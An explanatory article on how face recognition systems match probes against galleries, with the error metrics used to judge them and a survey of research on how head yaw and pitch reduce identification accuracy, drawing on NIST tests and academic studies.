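# Face recognition from different viewing angles and its use in surveillance

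## How does a computer match a face against a gallery?

Face recognition software tries to identify the person in a photograph by comparing it with photographs of people whose identities are already on record. People use it to unlock their phones, border officials use it to check travellers against their passports, and police use it to look for people in crowds or identify faces from security cameras. The stored photographs are called the gallery, and the new photograph is called the probe. If the gallery holds a picture of the person in the probe, that picture is the probe's mate.

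Current systems use deep neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that developers tune on large collections of example photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run public tests of face search since at least 2002. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports that developers attributed the large accuracy gains of the preceding five years to their move to such networks. How each commercial network works is a trade secret. Developers give NIST compiled software, and NIST measures its output. Details of the inner workings therefore have to come from published academic methods, which follow the same broad outline.

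### From photograph to embedding

First, a detector scans the image and marks a rectangle around each face it finds. This step can go wrong when a photograph contains a second face, such as one printed on a T-shirt. NIST found such photographs among the few misses that remained for the best algorithms in the 2019 test.

The software then locates landmarks, typically the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It rotates, scales and shifts the picture to bring those points as close as possible to fixed positions, then crops it to a standard frame. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses five facial points and a frame of 112 by 112 pixels.

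The network reduces that small crop's 37,632 colour values to a much shorter list of numbers, called the embedding. In ArcFace the list has 512 numbers, which together act as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. No single number need correspond to anything a person could name, such as the width of the nose. The network is designed to place photographs of the same person close together in this space and photographs of different people far apart.

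In the 2019 test, commercial embeddings, which NIST calls templates, ranged from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes. One developer's software cannot use another's templates.

### How training brings one person's photographs together

Raw photographs do not guarantee that property. Two pictures of one woman, one in sunlight and one in shade, may differ more pixel by pixel than pictures of two women in the same studio. Developers have to train the network to ignore differences such as lighting and register differences between faces.

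ArcFace is one standard way of doing so; *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) describes it as widely applied. Training starts from a collection of labelled photographs, and one of the sets that Deng and colleagues used holds 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. For each person, the training program keeps a reference direction in the embedding space, which serves as that person's centre. The program computes a photograph's embedding and measures the angle between it and every centre. If the angle to the right person's centre is not clearly the smallest, the program adjusts the network and the centres slightly to bring the photograph's embedding closer to the right centre. It repeats this over the whole collection many times.

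ArcFace introduced a fixed margin, which the program adds to the angle between a photograph and its own centre before comparing the angles. Deng and colleagues found that a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, worked best. Suppose a photograph lies 40 degrees from its own centre and 60 degrees from the nearest wrong one. Without the margin, the program already picks the right person. With it, the program treats the 40 degrees as 69 and picks the wrong person, so training keeps pulling the photograph in until it lies within about 31 degrees of its own centre. This makes the clusters tighter and the gaps between them wider.

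Some spread among pictures of one person is normal, even among the photographs used for training. In Deng and colleagues' training runs, the typical angle between a photograph and the centre of that person's cluster fell from near 90 degrees, as expected for random directions, to near 30.

After training, the developers discard the centres, because the people in a police or passport gallery are not the people in the training set. They keep only the part that turns a face into an embedding, and rely on it to produce sensible embeddings for people it was not trained on. To test this, Deng and colleagues removed from their training data anyone who also appeared in the test data.

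### Cosine similarity and the nearest neighbour

When an operator adds a photograph to a gallery, which is what the field means by enrolling someone, the system computes its embedding and stores it. A search computes the embedding of the probe and compares it with the stored ones. The comparison yields a similarity score, and the usual score in published work is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For embeddings x and y,

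cos θ = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where x · y means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The score is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Systems commonly rescale every embedding to length 1 beforehand, so that the division drops out and only the sum of products remains.

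In a two-dimensional example, the gallery holds two people, A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1), and the probe is at (0.8, 0.6). All three vectors have length 1. The probe's score against A is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, and its score against B is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The probe is about 37 degrees from A and 53 degrees from B. A is nearer, so nearest-neighbour matching gives the probe A's identity.

That arithmetic does not depend on the probe being a picture of A or B. If a third person, absent from the gallery, has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the scores are the same and A still comes first. A also comes first for a probe at (−0.6, −0.8), which points away from both entries, because it scores −0.6 against A and −0.8 against B. Some entry is always nearest, so being nearest does not show that it is the right person.

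Scores also have no common scale. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), gives the scores of four commercial algorithms on photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One from 2024 returned 6803.72 and one from 2025 returned 0.4118. Both were strong matches, since for either algorithm fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high. An algorithm from 2014 returned 2521, but nearly half of all pairs of different people would score that high with it. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing how often the same algorithm scores different people that high. A low score doesn't show that two faces differ, because a poor photograph of the right person also produces one, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021).

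Some developers organise the gallery so that the software can skip most entries instead of comparing the probe with each one. The fastest algorithm in NIST's 2019 test searched a gallery of 12 million people in 850 microseconds on a single processor core.

### Three ways to use the scores

The simplest task is one-to-one verification, which compares a face with a single photograph and involves no ranking. At a passport gate, for example, the system scores how closely the traveller's live face matches the passport photograph. The gate opens if the score reaches the threshold the operator has chosen.

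The other two tasks are harder because they search a whole gallery. Grother, Ngan and colleagues (2017) explain in *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)* that a search of N people must correctly reject N − 1 of them if the person being searched for is enrolled, and all N if not.

In a search with a threshold, the system returns only the gallery entries that score at or above it, and often none do. Watchlists work this way. Most passers-by are not on the list, so the system should return no match for most faces, and a human looks only when there is an alert. A gym that admits members by face runs the same kind of search, but nearly everyone at the door should be in the gallery. Both operators set the threshold high, the gym to keep intruders out and the watchlist operator to limit false alerts.

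An investigative search uses no threshold and returns a fixed number of candidates, ranked by score, for a person to examine. Police typically run one when they have a crime-scene picture and no name. Grother illustrates the difference with a list of eight candidates whose top three scores are 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626. An investigator would see all eight. A system with a threshold of 3.0 would return only the first, and would miss the mate if it were second, at 2.998.

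As in the two-dimensional example, somebody is always nearest, so a search that returns a fixed number of candidates fills its list even when the person is not in the gallery. NIST therefore puts the false alarm rate of such a search, by itself, at 100%. Avoiding a false match then depends on the reviewer being willing to conclude that none of the candidates is right.

### The error rates

For single comparisons there are two ways to be wrong. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that the system rejects, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts. With T for the threshold:

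FNMR(T) = same-person pairs scoring below T ÷ all same-person pairs

FMR(T) = different-person pairs scoring T or higher ÷ all different-person pairs

Raising the threshold T lowers the false match rate (FMR) and raises the false non-match rate (FNMR), or leaves them unchanged. If an algorithm cannot produce an embedding from a photograph, Grother and colleagues give every comparison with that photograph the lowest possible score. This raises the algorithm's FNMR and slightly lowers its FMR.

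Searches need their own pair, which NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) defines in terms of the gallery size N, the number R of top candidates that anyone examines, and the threshold T. The miss rate is formally the false negative identification rate (FNIR), and the false alarm rate is the false positive identification rate (FPIR):

FNIR(N, R, T) = searches with a mate in which the mate falls outside the top R or scores below T ÷ all searches with a mate

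FPIR(N, T) = searches without a mate that return anyone at T or higher ÷ all searches without a mate

The two rates have different denominators, so neither can be calculated from the other. FPIR counts searches rather than wrong names, so a search that returns five strangers above the threshold is one false alarm. FNIR counts a miss the same way whether the mate scored too low, the detector overlooked the face, or the program crashed.

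Academic papers more often report rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches with a mate in which the mate comes first. NIST writes T = 0 for a search without a threshold, so in its notation

rank-1 accuracy = 1 − FNIR(N, 1, 0).

Rank-1 accuracy applies no threshold, so it gives full credit when the correct person ranks first, even with a low score. It also leaves out searches for people who are not in the gallery. In the two-person example, if the probe shows A, the search succeeds by rank-1 accuracy and at a threshold of 0.7, but it is a miss at 0.9. If the probe shows a stranger, the 0.7 threshold produces a false alarm and the 0.9 threshold correctly returns nothing.

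NIST prefers to publish miss rates instead of success rates because a small drop in a high success rate can mean a large relative increase in misses. For example, when success falls from 98.5% to 97%, the miss rate doubles from 1.5% to 3%.

### Yaw, pitch and roll

Three angles describe how a head is turned relative to the camera, and all three are zero when the person faces the camera squarely. NIST publishes definitions of them alongside its *Best Practice Recommendation for the Capture of Mugshots* (1997), which covers the photographs that police take of people in custody.

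Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis, as in shaking the head. At 45 degrees the camera captures a half profile, and at 90 a full profile with one eye hidden. By convention yaw is positive when people turn to their own left, though most accuracy figures ignore the sign. Pitch is rotation about the axis that runs from ear to ear, as in nodding. A camera mounted high on a wall gets much the same view of a level head as a level camera gets of a bowed head, so the angle of the camera counts as pitch too. Roll is rotation about the axis from the front of the head to the back, as in tilting the head towards a shoulder.

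A real pose usually combines these rotations, and their order affects the result, so NIST specifies roll first, then pitch, then yaw. The stated angles are approximate. Even for posed custody photographs at its more demanding levels, NIST's guidance allows the yaw of a non-frontal picture to be uncertain by up to 10 degrees.

### Why galleries are mostly frontal

The large collections of identified faces come from passport offices, visa sections and police stations, which all photograph people from the front. The common standard for passports is Doc 9303, published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. According to NIST, ICAO's portrait specification derives from an international standard for frontal images. ICAO's *Doc 9303 8th edition* (2021), a presentation of the current version, lists a technical report on portrait quality among the additions.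 National offices build on Doc 9303. Latvia's *Requirements for digital face image (an electronically delivered photograph)* (2025) refer to it for the photograph's general specification, and specify a true likeness of the holder in a file of at least 535 by 424 pixels.

Police have taken side views for more than a century, but as a supplement to the frontal photograph. Under the 1997 recommendation, the frontal pose "shall always be captured", with profiles and intermediate angles in addition. NIST notes that the profile photographs are useful to human examiners but would not ordinarily be used in automated face recognition. The frontal photographs follow the standard reasonably well. In the custody photographs that NIST assembled for its 2019 test, the most common departure was a mild turn of the head.

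One technical reason to keep a standard photograph is that different developers' embeddings are incompatible, so agencies cannot exchange them or reuse them in a new supplier's software. Agencies instead keep and exchange photographs, and compute new embeddings from them. Because the photograph has to work with every system, including future ones, a frontal view under even light is the safest choice.

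Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions under which users can expect face recognition to succeed, and gives its limits for pose as 5 degrees of yaw, 5 of pitch and 8 of roll. A passport office can reject a photograph outside these limits, but nobody can do that with a passer-by.

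## Why does a turned head make matching harder?

When a passer-by glances at a shop window, the camera captures a very different view of the face from the one in the stored photo. Ding and Tao (2016), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Pose-Invariant Face Recognition*, conclude that a change of pose often alters a face's appearance more than a change of person does. This is partly because the head is rounded, so turning it hides some features and shifts the rest. The software adds to the problem because it aligns faces using landmarks that a turned head may hide, and its training photographs include few profiles.

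### What the camera loses and gains

At 0 degrees of yaw, a photograph shows both eyes, both cheeks and the whole mouth. By about 30 degrees, the far cheek looks narrower and more of the near ear is visible. At 45 degrees, much of the far side of the face is hidden. As the head turns further, the bridge of the nose begins to cover the far eye, and at 90 degrees only one eye and half the mouth are visible. The photograph then also shows the whole ear, the jawline and the outline of the forehead, nose and chin, which are barely visible from the front.

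When a head turns, it hides part of the face from the camera, which is called self-occlusion. The newly visible parts help little to make up for this loss when the gallery photographs are frontal. A distinctive ear, for example, helps only if the gallery photograph shows it too.

### How projection moves the features

The features that stay in view also change their apparent positions. Take the point midway between the eyes as the origin, and measure x sideways, y upwards and z forwards out of the face. If the camera is far enough away to ignore perspective, a yaw of θ moves a point to

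x′ = x cos θ + z sin θ, y′ = y.

Suppose the pupils are 6 cm apart and the tip of the nose is 3 cm in front of them. From the front, the nose lies midway between the eyes. When the head turns 45 degrees, the pupils appear 4.2 cm apart and the nose tip appears 2.1 cm to the side of their midpoint, directly below the far eye. At 60 degrees, the pupils appear 3 cm apart and the nose tip has moved past the far eye.

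When a head turns, features at different depths move by different amounts, so no uniform stretch of the flat picture turns one view into the other. Ding and Tao note that, for software, this means a given spot in the image no longer shows the same feature, and the warping of the skin's texture is easy to mistake for a difference between two people.

At 90 degrees the formula reduces to x′ = z. A profile therefore records depth and height, while a frontal photograph records width and height, so height is the only measurement they share. How far the nose projects is obvious in profile, but from the front it can be inferred only from shading and perspective. *The view tolerance of human identity recognition depends on horizontal face information* reports a related result: a simple computer model that matched faces across viewpoints did best with horizontal structure in the image, which would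 include the lines of the eyes and mouth, and much worse with structure at other orientations. People also relied on horizontal structure, though less exclusively.

### What alignment can and cannot undo

Alignment can undo roll. If someone leans their head 20 degrees towards a shoulder, the line between the eyes slopes by 20 degrees, and the software turns the picture back. According to *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022), roll should therefore affect accuracy the least of the three angles.

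Rotating, scaling and shifting a picture can't correct for yaw, because yaw changes the proportions of the face in the picture and these operations preserve them. In the 60-degree example, the eyes appear half as far apart as they do from the front, while the face is as tall as before. Doubling the size of the picture would restore the spacing of the eyes, but it would also double the height of the face and push the mouth and chin out of place. A fit to all five landmarks is a compromise that leaves most of them out of place.

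When a head is turned close to full profile, some landmarks are hidden. The usual five include both eyes and both corners of the mouth, so a program that must return all five has to estimate where the hidden ones are. A bad estimate tilts the crop or gives it the wrong scale. Matching can be harder even when the landmarks are correct. Ding and Tao cite earlier work on software that compared small patches around each landmark. In extreme poses, the patches around the nose tip and the mouth corners included background as well as face.

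Pitch changes the vertical proportions instead. For a camera raised by an angle φ above a level face, the formulas are

x′ = x, y′ = y cos φ − z sin φ.

Suppose the mouth is 7 cm directly below the eyes, and the nose tip is 4 cm below the eyes and sticks out 3 cm. From the front, the nose tip and mouth appear 3 cm apart. This gap shrinks to 1.1 cm from 30 degrees above and grows to 4.1 cm from 30 degrees below. A ceiling camera also captures more of the forehead and hair and less of the chin.

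Lighting may matter more for pitch than for yaw. Favelle, Hill and Claes (2017), in *About Face*, used three-dimensional head models to vary viewpoint and lighting separately, and asked people to match unfamiliar faces. Both rotations affected performance. The direction of the light made little or no difference with yaw, but it did affect performance with pitch for front views and views from below. The pattern was similar whether the head or the camera moved.

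Yaw alone preserves heights and pitch alone preserves widths, but the two together preserve neither. According to *M2FPA* (2019), faces in surveillance images often have large yaw and pitch together, whereas earlier research databases often varied only the yaw. Its database covers both, with 397,544 images of 229 people. Ding and Tao add that people far from a camera tend to be unaware of it, so images of turned faces often also have low resolution and uneven light.

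### Few profiles to learn from

Training collections consist largely of photographs from the web, where most people face the camera. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022) reports that about 5% of the images in VGGFace, a collection of 2.6 million images of 2,622 celebrities, are profiles. *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (2023) found that CASIA-WebFace, another collection of celebrity photographs, is strongly biased towards frontal and nearly frontal images. It found the same bias in collections of computer-generated faces, some of which closely followed the poses in the photographs used to train their generators.

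Each training photograph adjusts the network slightly, so poses that are rare in the training data account for few of the adjustments. *Attention-guided Progressive Mapping for Profile Face Recognition* (Huang and Ding, 2021) identifies this imbalance as one of two main reasons for the loss of accuracy across poses. The other is that turning the head changes which parts of the face are visible to the camera.

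Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2017) used artificial faces to isolate the effect of training in *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems*. They rendered three-dimensional heads of 30 invented people so that they could set the yaw exactly and control which angles appeared in the training images. When the training images covered all angles evenly, a network called AlexNet identified 99.98% of the test images. When the same number of training images was concentrated around the frontal view, it identified 99.23%, and the errors were concentrated in the extreme poses. When the training images stopped at 45 degrees to either side, AlexNet identified 77.6% of test images across the full range, and a larger network, VGG-16, identified 85.9%. Both did well at the angles they had trained on and much worse beyond them.

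In that experiment, training evenly across poses almost removed the loss, but the task was easier than a gallery search. The networks had to recognise the same 30 people they had trained on, and the training images included each person in profile. A police gallery may hold one frontal photograph of someone who was not in the training data. Kortylewski and colleagues came closer to that situation by training the networks on different ranges of poses for different people. The networks then had major difficulties, which suggests that training on some people in profile taught them little about how others would look from the side. Both networks are now old, and current training sets contain thousands of times as many people, so the size of these effects may not carry over to newer systems.

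*Training Deep Face Recognition Systems with Synthetic Data* (2018), a follow-up by the same group, found a similar dependence in a different network. The network performed significantly worse when its synthetic training faces were turned no more than 35 degrees from frontal than when they covered the full range of yaw.

### How the embedding moves

Huang and Ding compared the largest numbers in the embeddings of a frontal and a profile photograph of one person. Some positions in the list had large values for both photographs, and others for only one. A simplified example shows what this does to the similarity score. Suppose both embeddings have length 1 and share a component of size a, and the rest of each points in a direction that the other doesn't use:

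frontal = (a, √(1 − a²), 0)

profile = (a, 0, √(1 − a²))

Their similarity score is a². If a is 0.9, the score is 0.81 and the embeddings are 36 degrees apart. If a is 0.7, the score is 0.49 and the angle is 61 degrees. If a is 0.4, the score is 0.16 and the angle is 81 degrees. Embeddings of different people tend to lie around 90 degrees apart, with some spread, so a pair 81 degrees apart is hard to tell from a pair that belongs to two different people.

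In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) examined this spread in real photographs. They trained 180 networks and measured the average cosine between embeddings of the same person. In one comparison, they used the same 500 celebrities twice, once with only frontal photographs and once with profiles included, so that only the pose differed. Adding the profiles made each person's cluster looser. They were studying whether a tight cluster reveals that someone was in the training set, and they warn that differences in pose can exaggerate that signal.

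### Evidence from synthetic faces

Nzalasse, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *SIG*, plotted the scores of same-person pairs using invented people. Their ControlFace10k dataset contains 10,008 images of 3,336 synthetic identities, with each person shown facing left, forwards and right. They made the images with Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, and balanced them by age, gender and ethnic group. For comparison, they generated three frontal images of each of another 3,360 identities. They scored both sets with ArcFace and a lighter network, GhostFaceNet.

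Same-person scores formed a sharp peak at the high end for the frontal set, but were lower and much more spread out for ControlFace10k. Nzalasse and colleagues show the scores as curves and give no averages, so the direction of the shift is clearer than its size. On their scale, two embeddings at right angles score 0.5, rather than the 0 of a plain cosine. Scores for frontal pairs of different people centred near 0.5.

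They read the result as a sign that the networks are less consistent across poses. But the image generator may partly explain it. The generator doesn't rotate a three-dimensional model of a head, and if it draws a slightly different person from the side, even a perfect recognition system should give a lower score. The rendered heads that Kortylewski and colleagues used avoid this problem, because every view comes from the same three-dimensional shape.

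A more serious weakness of ControlFace10k is that networks that did better on real faces tended to do worse on it. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, ran 24 networks on 12 synthetic datasets and seven sets of real photographs. Error rates on ControlFace10k had an average correlation of −0.46 with those on the real photographs. One reason was that its different identities looked too much alike, a fault that *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) also describes in several early synthetic training sets. This fault doesn't refute the drop in same-person scores, but it makes ControlFace10k a poor guide to how close those scores come to scores for pairs of different people.

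MorphFace and Vec2Face, two of the datasets that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested, contain better synthetic faces. Their results had an average correlation of 0.90 with those of the real tests, and they agreed with the real tests on the ranking of networks about as closely as the real tests agreed with one another. They were less reliable for absolute error rates. With the threshold set to accept one in 1,000 pairs of different people, their false non-match rates differed from those on real photographs by an average of 11 to 12 percentage points. Synthetic faces can therefore help to compare networks, and rendered heads can isolate a single cause, but the error rate for real people at a given angle has to be measured on photographs of real people.

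### The angle between the two photographs

The difficulty comes more from the difference in pose between the two photographs than from the pose of either one. Two photographs of someone's left profile show the same surfaces with nearly the same projection. In the simplified example, both would have the embedding (a, 0, √(1 − a²)) and score 1 against each other, however low either scored against the frontal photograph. In its review of earlier research, *Twin identification over viewpoint change* (Parde, Strehle and colleagues, 2022) describes a general rule that both algorithms and people are more accurate when two photographs are alike in pose, lighting and expression.

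A left and a right profile are 180 degrees apart and show opposite sides of the face. But faces are roughly symmetrical, so a mirrored left profile looks much like a right one. Developers commonly flip training images at random (e.g. Huang and Ding; Öztürk and Marcel), which should teach the network to place the two profiles closer together.

Parde and colleagues note that embeddings retain information about viewpoint as well as identity, so two strangers in profile may get a higher similarity score than they would if one of them faced the camera. Huang and Ding observe that embeddings of extreme profiles tend to separate people less well. Two profiles may therefore be easier to match than a profile and a frontal photograph, but harder than two frontal photographs.

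### People compared with algorithms

Tests with people suggest that a profile and a frontal photograph usually have enough in common to identify someone, so better training might help. In *Generalization across view in face memory and face matching*, Estudillo and Bindemann (2014) showed 40 students pairs of unfamiliar faces side by side. When one face was frontal and the other in profile, the students judged over 87% of pairs correctly, and 18% of the students scored at least 95%. In a second experiment, removing the hair and the outline of the head did not make the change of view more harmful. Changing the view harmed memory far more than matching. The students recognised 66% of the faces they had studied if the view stayed the same and 37% if it changed.

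In studies from 2016, algorithms were less accurate than people at matching frontal photographs to profiles. For *Frontal to Profile Face Verification in the Wild*, Sengupta, Chen and colleagues (2016) collected photographs of celebrities from the front and the side. People judged 96.24% of frontal pairs correctly and 94.57% of frontal-to-profile pairs. A deep network was as accurate as people on frontal pairs but judged only 84.91% of frontal-to-profile pairs correctly. Blanton (2016), in *A Comparison of Human and Automated Face Verification Accuracy*, also found that people were far more accurate than algorithms on photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions.

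By 2022 a network had overtaken most people on a similar task. Parde and colleagues tested 87 students and a deep network on posed photographs, some of which showed identical twins. Every pair included a frontal face, and the other face was frontal or turned by 45 or 90 degrees. They measured accuracy as the chance that a random same-person pair gets a higher rating than a random pair of different people, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. The students averaged:

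| Angle of the second face | Against unrelated people | Against identical twins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0.969 | 0.874 |
| 45 degrees | 0.933 | 0.691 |
| 90 degrees | 0.869 | 0.652 |

Parde and colleagues report that the network scored 1.0 against unrelated people and 0.96 against twins. They say its accuracy also declined as the angle grew, though it matched or beat the best students in nearly every condition. The students had no special training, and professional face examiners would probably have done better.

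The perfect score comes from a small test in which each angle had 40 same-person pairs and 40 pairs of unrelated people. In all 1,600 possible comparisons between the two kinds of pair at each angle, the network scored the same-person pair higher. But in a search through a gallery of millions, far more strangers could outscore the right person.

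## How does accuracy fall as the angle grows?

Researchers measure the loss of accuracy by photographing a group of people from many angles, putting the frontal photographs in a gallery, and searching it with the photographs from each of the other angles. Accuracy typically stays high at first as the angle grows, then drops steeply. In 2001 the drop came at roughly 30 degrees of yaw. For a network trained with ArcFace, it now comes after 60 degrees, and the loss is severe only near full profile.

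### FaceIt and VGG-Face

Gross, Shi and Cohn (2001), in *Quo vadis Face Recognition?*, tested FaceIt, a leading commercial system of the time, on PIE, a collection of photos of 68 people taken by 13 synchronised cameras. FaceIt's maker, Visionics, said the system could handle turns of up to 35 degrees in any direction. When the gallery held frontal photos, FaceIt identified 93% of people at about 16 degrees of yaw. At about 32 degrees it identified 75% on one side and 62% on the other, and at about 45 degrees at most 13%. From the outermost cameras it identified 3%, compared with the 1.5% expected from guessing among 68 people. When the gallery held profile photos, it identified at most 4% of people from any other camera.

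The exact angle at which accuracy drops is uncertain. Gross and colleagues conclude that FaceIt's accuracy stayed above 90% up to 32 degrees, but their results table shows the lower figures given above. They also describe the cameras as about 22.5 degrees apart and running from profile to profile, whereas the table puts neighbouring cameras about 16 degrees apart and the outermost at 62 and 66 degrees. If the spacing was 22.5 degrees, the drop would come at 45 degrees.

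Deep networks could recognize faces at larger angles. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Learning Based Representation for Face Recognition* (Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel, 2016) tested VGG-Face, a network trained on the VGGFace celebrity photographs. The gallery held one frontal photograph of each of 994 people from Color FERET, an older collection of posed photographs. The test matched each probe, or photograph to be identified, to the gallery entry with the highest cosine similarity. VGG-Face identified 97 to 98% of probes at 22.5 degrees, 88 to 92% at 67.5 degrees, and 41 to 45% in full profile.

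A smaller network, Lightened CNN, identified only 26% of faces at 22.5 degrees and about 1% in profile. Yet the two networks had similar scores on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a widely used test of whether a network can tell if two photographs show the same person (98.95% for VGG-Face and 98.13% for Lightened CNN). Ding and Tao report that more than 96% of LFW images show faces within 30 degrees of frontal, so a high score is weak evidence that a network can recognize turned faces. Lightened CNN also identified only 21% of frontal faces when the lighting changed, so pose was not its only difficulty.

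### UHDB31 and Multi-PIE

UHDB31 contains photographs of 77 people in 21 poses (seven yaw angles at each of three pitch angles) under 18 kinds of lighting. In *Fully Associative Patch-based 1-to-N Matcher for Face Recognition*, Zhang and Kakadiaris (2018) used only the photographs taken in natural lighting, with the frontal ones as the gallery and each of the other 20 poses as a separate set of probes. When the head was level, FaceNet, a network trained on 200 million images, identified 99% of people at 60 degrees of yaw, and 84% and 91% in the two profile views.

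On UHDB31, VGG-Face identified 22% and 27% of faces in profile. That is little more than half its rate on Color FERET, although the UHDB31 gallery was 13 times smaller and should have been easier to search. The two experiments must differ in something besides the angle, perhaps in how the researchers cropped the faces. Results from different collections therefore can't be combined into a single curve of accuracy against angle.

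Multi-PIE, the successor to PIE, has more than 750,000 images of 337 people in 15 poses and 19 kinds of lighting. Its Setting 2 lets researchers train on 200 of the people and test on the other 137. In *Towards Large-Scale Pose-Invariant Face Recognition Using Face Defrontalization*, Mesec and Jović (2025) used those 137 people to test a 50-layer network trained with ArcFace on 5.8 million other photographs. The network identified everyone at angles up to 45 degrees, but its accuracy then fell increasingly fast, to 99.5% at 60 degrees, 95.6% at 75 and 70.0% at 90. Light CNN, an older network they list for comparison, identified 62.1% at 60 degrees and 5.5% at 90.

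Good networks now score about the same on Multi-PIE at moderate angles, but their scores still differ at 75 and 90 degrees. Some methods reach up to 93% accuracy in profile after training on the 200 people in Multi-PIE who are not used for testing. Mesec and Jović suspect that these methods have adapted specifically to Multi-PIE. When they added the highest-scoring method to their own network, its accuracy on a different set of profiles fell.

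Huang and Xiang (2026), in *Let the Gallery Learn Itself*, report much lower figures for another 50-layer ArcFace network: 91.2% at 0 degrees, 71.2% at 45 and 65.8% at 60. But they simulated the yaw by altering embeddings instead of using photographs taken at each angle, and acknowledge that this leaves out effects such as self-occlusion. The comparison below omits their figures because they don't measure how the network handles turned faces.

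### Training on one range of angles at a time

In 2025, Ung, Mantini and Shah, in *Minimizing Number of Distinct Poses for Pose-Invariant Face Recognition*, divided the M2FPA photographs into seven ranges of yaw and tested every combination of probe range and gallery range. They took an ArcFace network trained mostly on frontal photographs and trained it further on one range at a time. They kept 67 people for testing. The gallery held 15 photographs of each person, and the match was again the entry with the highest cosine similarity. Each test used one probe per person, so a single error lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

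With a gallery of faces within 15 degrees of frontal, the network identified 97 to 99% of probes turned by 15 to 45 degrees and 91% of those turned by 45 to 70 degrees. From 70 to 90 degrees, it identified only 12% of faces turned to one side and 22% of those turned to the other. Both results are far below the 70% that Mesec and Jović found at 90 degrees, although the gallery here had fewer people and more photographs of each.

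The extra training probably explains much of this gap. Ung and colleagues trained the network on the same range of angles as the probes, so its extra training before the profile searches used only profiles. When they reversed the search, with frontal probes, profile galleries and extra training on frontal faces, accuracy was 85% and 91%. Both searches compare frontal photographs with profiles, and cosine similarity is the same in either direction, so the main difference is the training. The figures of 12% and 22% probably reflect a network that had become worse at recognising frontal faces, and they are a poor guide to the original network's accuracy.

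Training on a mix of poses avoided the problem. Ung and colleagues looked for the smallest set of poses that would give even accuracy at all angles, and settled on three, frontal and 45 degrees to each side. After extra training on these poses, the network identified 100% of probes at the same angles against the frontal gallery and 93 to 96% against the profile galleries.

The table compares percentage rank-1 accuracy in these experiments. All the galleries are frontal, and the angles are degrees of yaw. A range usually covers turns to the left and right.

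| Experiment | People | Algorithm | Matching rule | 15–23° | 30–32° | 44–47° | 60–68° | 75° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues, PIE | 68 | FaceIt | Highest FaceIt score | 93 | 62–75 | 3–13 | 3 | – | – |
| Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel, Color FERET | 994 | VGG-Face | Highest cosine | 97–98 | – | – | 88–92 | – | 41–45 |
| Zhang and Kakadiaris, UHDB31 | 77 | VGG-Face | Highest score | – | 100 | – | 88–94 | – | 22–27 |
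| Zhang and Kakadiaris, UHDB31 | 77 | FaceNet | Highest score | – | 100 | – | 99 | – | 84–91 |
| Mesec and Jović, Multi-PIE | 137 | Light CNN | Highest score | 98.6 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 62.1 | 24.2 | 5.5 |
| Mesec and Jović, Multi-PIE | 137 | ArcFace | Highest score | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 95.6 | 70.0 |
| Ung and colleagues, M2FPA | 67 | ArcFace with extra training | Highest cosine, 15 photographs per person | – | 97–99 (15–45°) | – | 91 (45–70°) | – | 12–22 (70–90°) |

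For some uses, the range of angles over which accuracy barely changes matters more than the drop beyond it. Travellers at a border checkpoint may need several attempts to hold a precisely frontal pose, so a looser limit on head angle would speed up the queue. Kurz, Carnap and Henniger (2026) tested such limits for the live photograph in *Impact of Head Pose Angles on Face Image Quality and Recognition Performance*, using head angles computed by the Open Source Face Image Quality software.

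### Looking up and looking down

UHDB31 also shows what pitch adds. FaceNet's rank-1 accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Pitch | 0° yaw | 30° yaw | 60° yaw | 90° yaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30° | 100 | 99–100 | 92–95 | 58–60 |
| 0° | (gallery) | 100 | 99 | 84–91 |
| −30° | 99 | 97–99 | 80–90 | 35–44 |

A pitch of 30 degrees lowered FaceNet's accuracy by at most one percentage point when the face was otherwise frontal, but by 26 to 56 points when it was in profile. The two rotations together therefore reduce accuracy by much more than the sum of their separate effects, which fits the fact that the combination preserves neither the heights nor the widths of the face. A camera near the ceiling records this combination when it films someone from the side.

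Ung and colleagues found that pitch had a larger effect, which clearly differed between its two directions. Their probes had a yaw of 0 or 45 degrees and a pitch of −30 or +30. When the gallery contained frontal-yaw photographs with a mixture of pitches, the network identified 96% of the negative-pitch probes and 84% of the positive-pitch ones. Averaged over galleries at all yaw angles, it identified 88% and 75%. It also identified more of the negative-pitch probes when the gallery contained only level and positive-pitch faces (84% against 79%). The gap was wider when the gallery contained only level and negative-pitch faces (91% against 58%).

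In *Pose Impact Estimation on Face Recognition using 3D-Aware Synthetic Data*, Grimmer, Rathgeb and Busch (2023) used synthetic faces to study pitch. Their Syn-YawPitch dataset has 144 views of each of 1,000 faces, made with EG3D, an image generator that represents a face in three dimensions so that its shape stays consistent as the view changes. They used ArcFace, three other published networks and a commercial product to compare each view with the same person's frontal image, without searching a gallery. They measured false non-match rates with the threshold set to accept 1% of pairs of different people.

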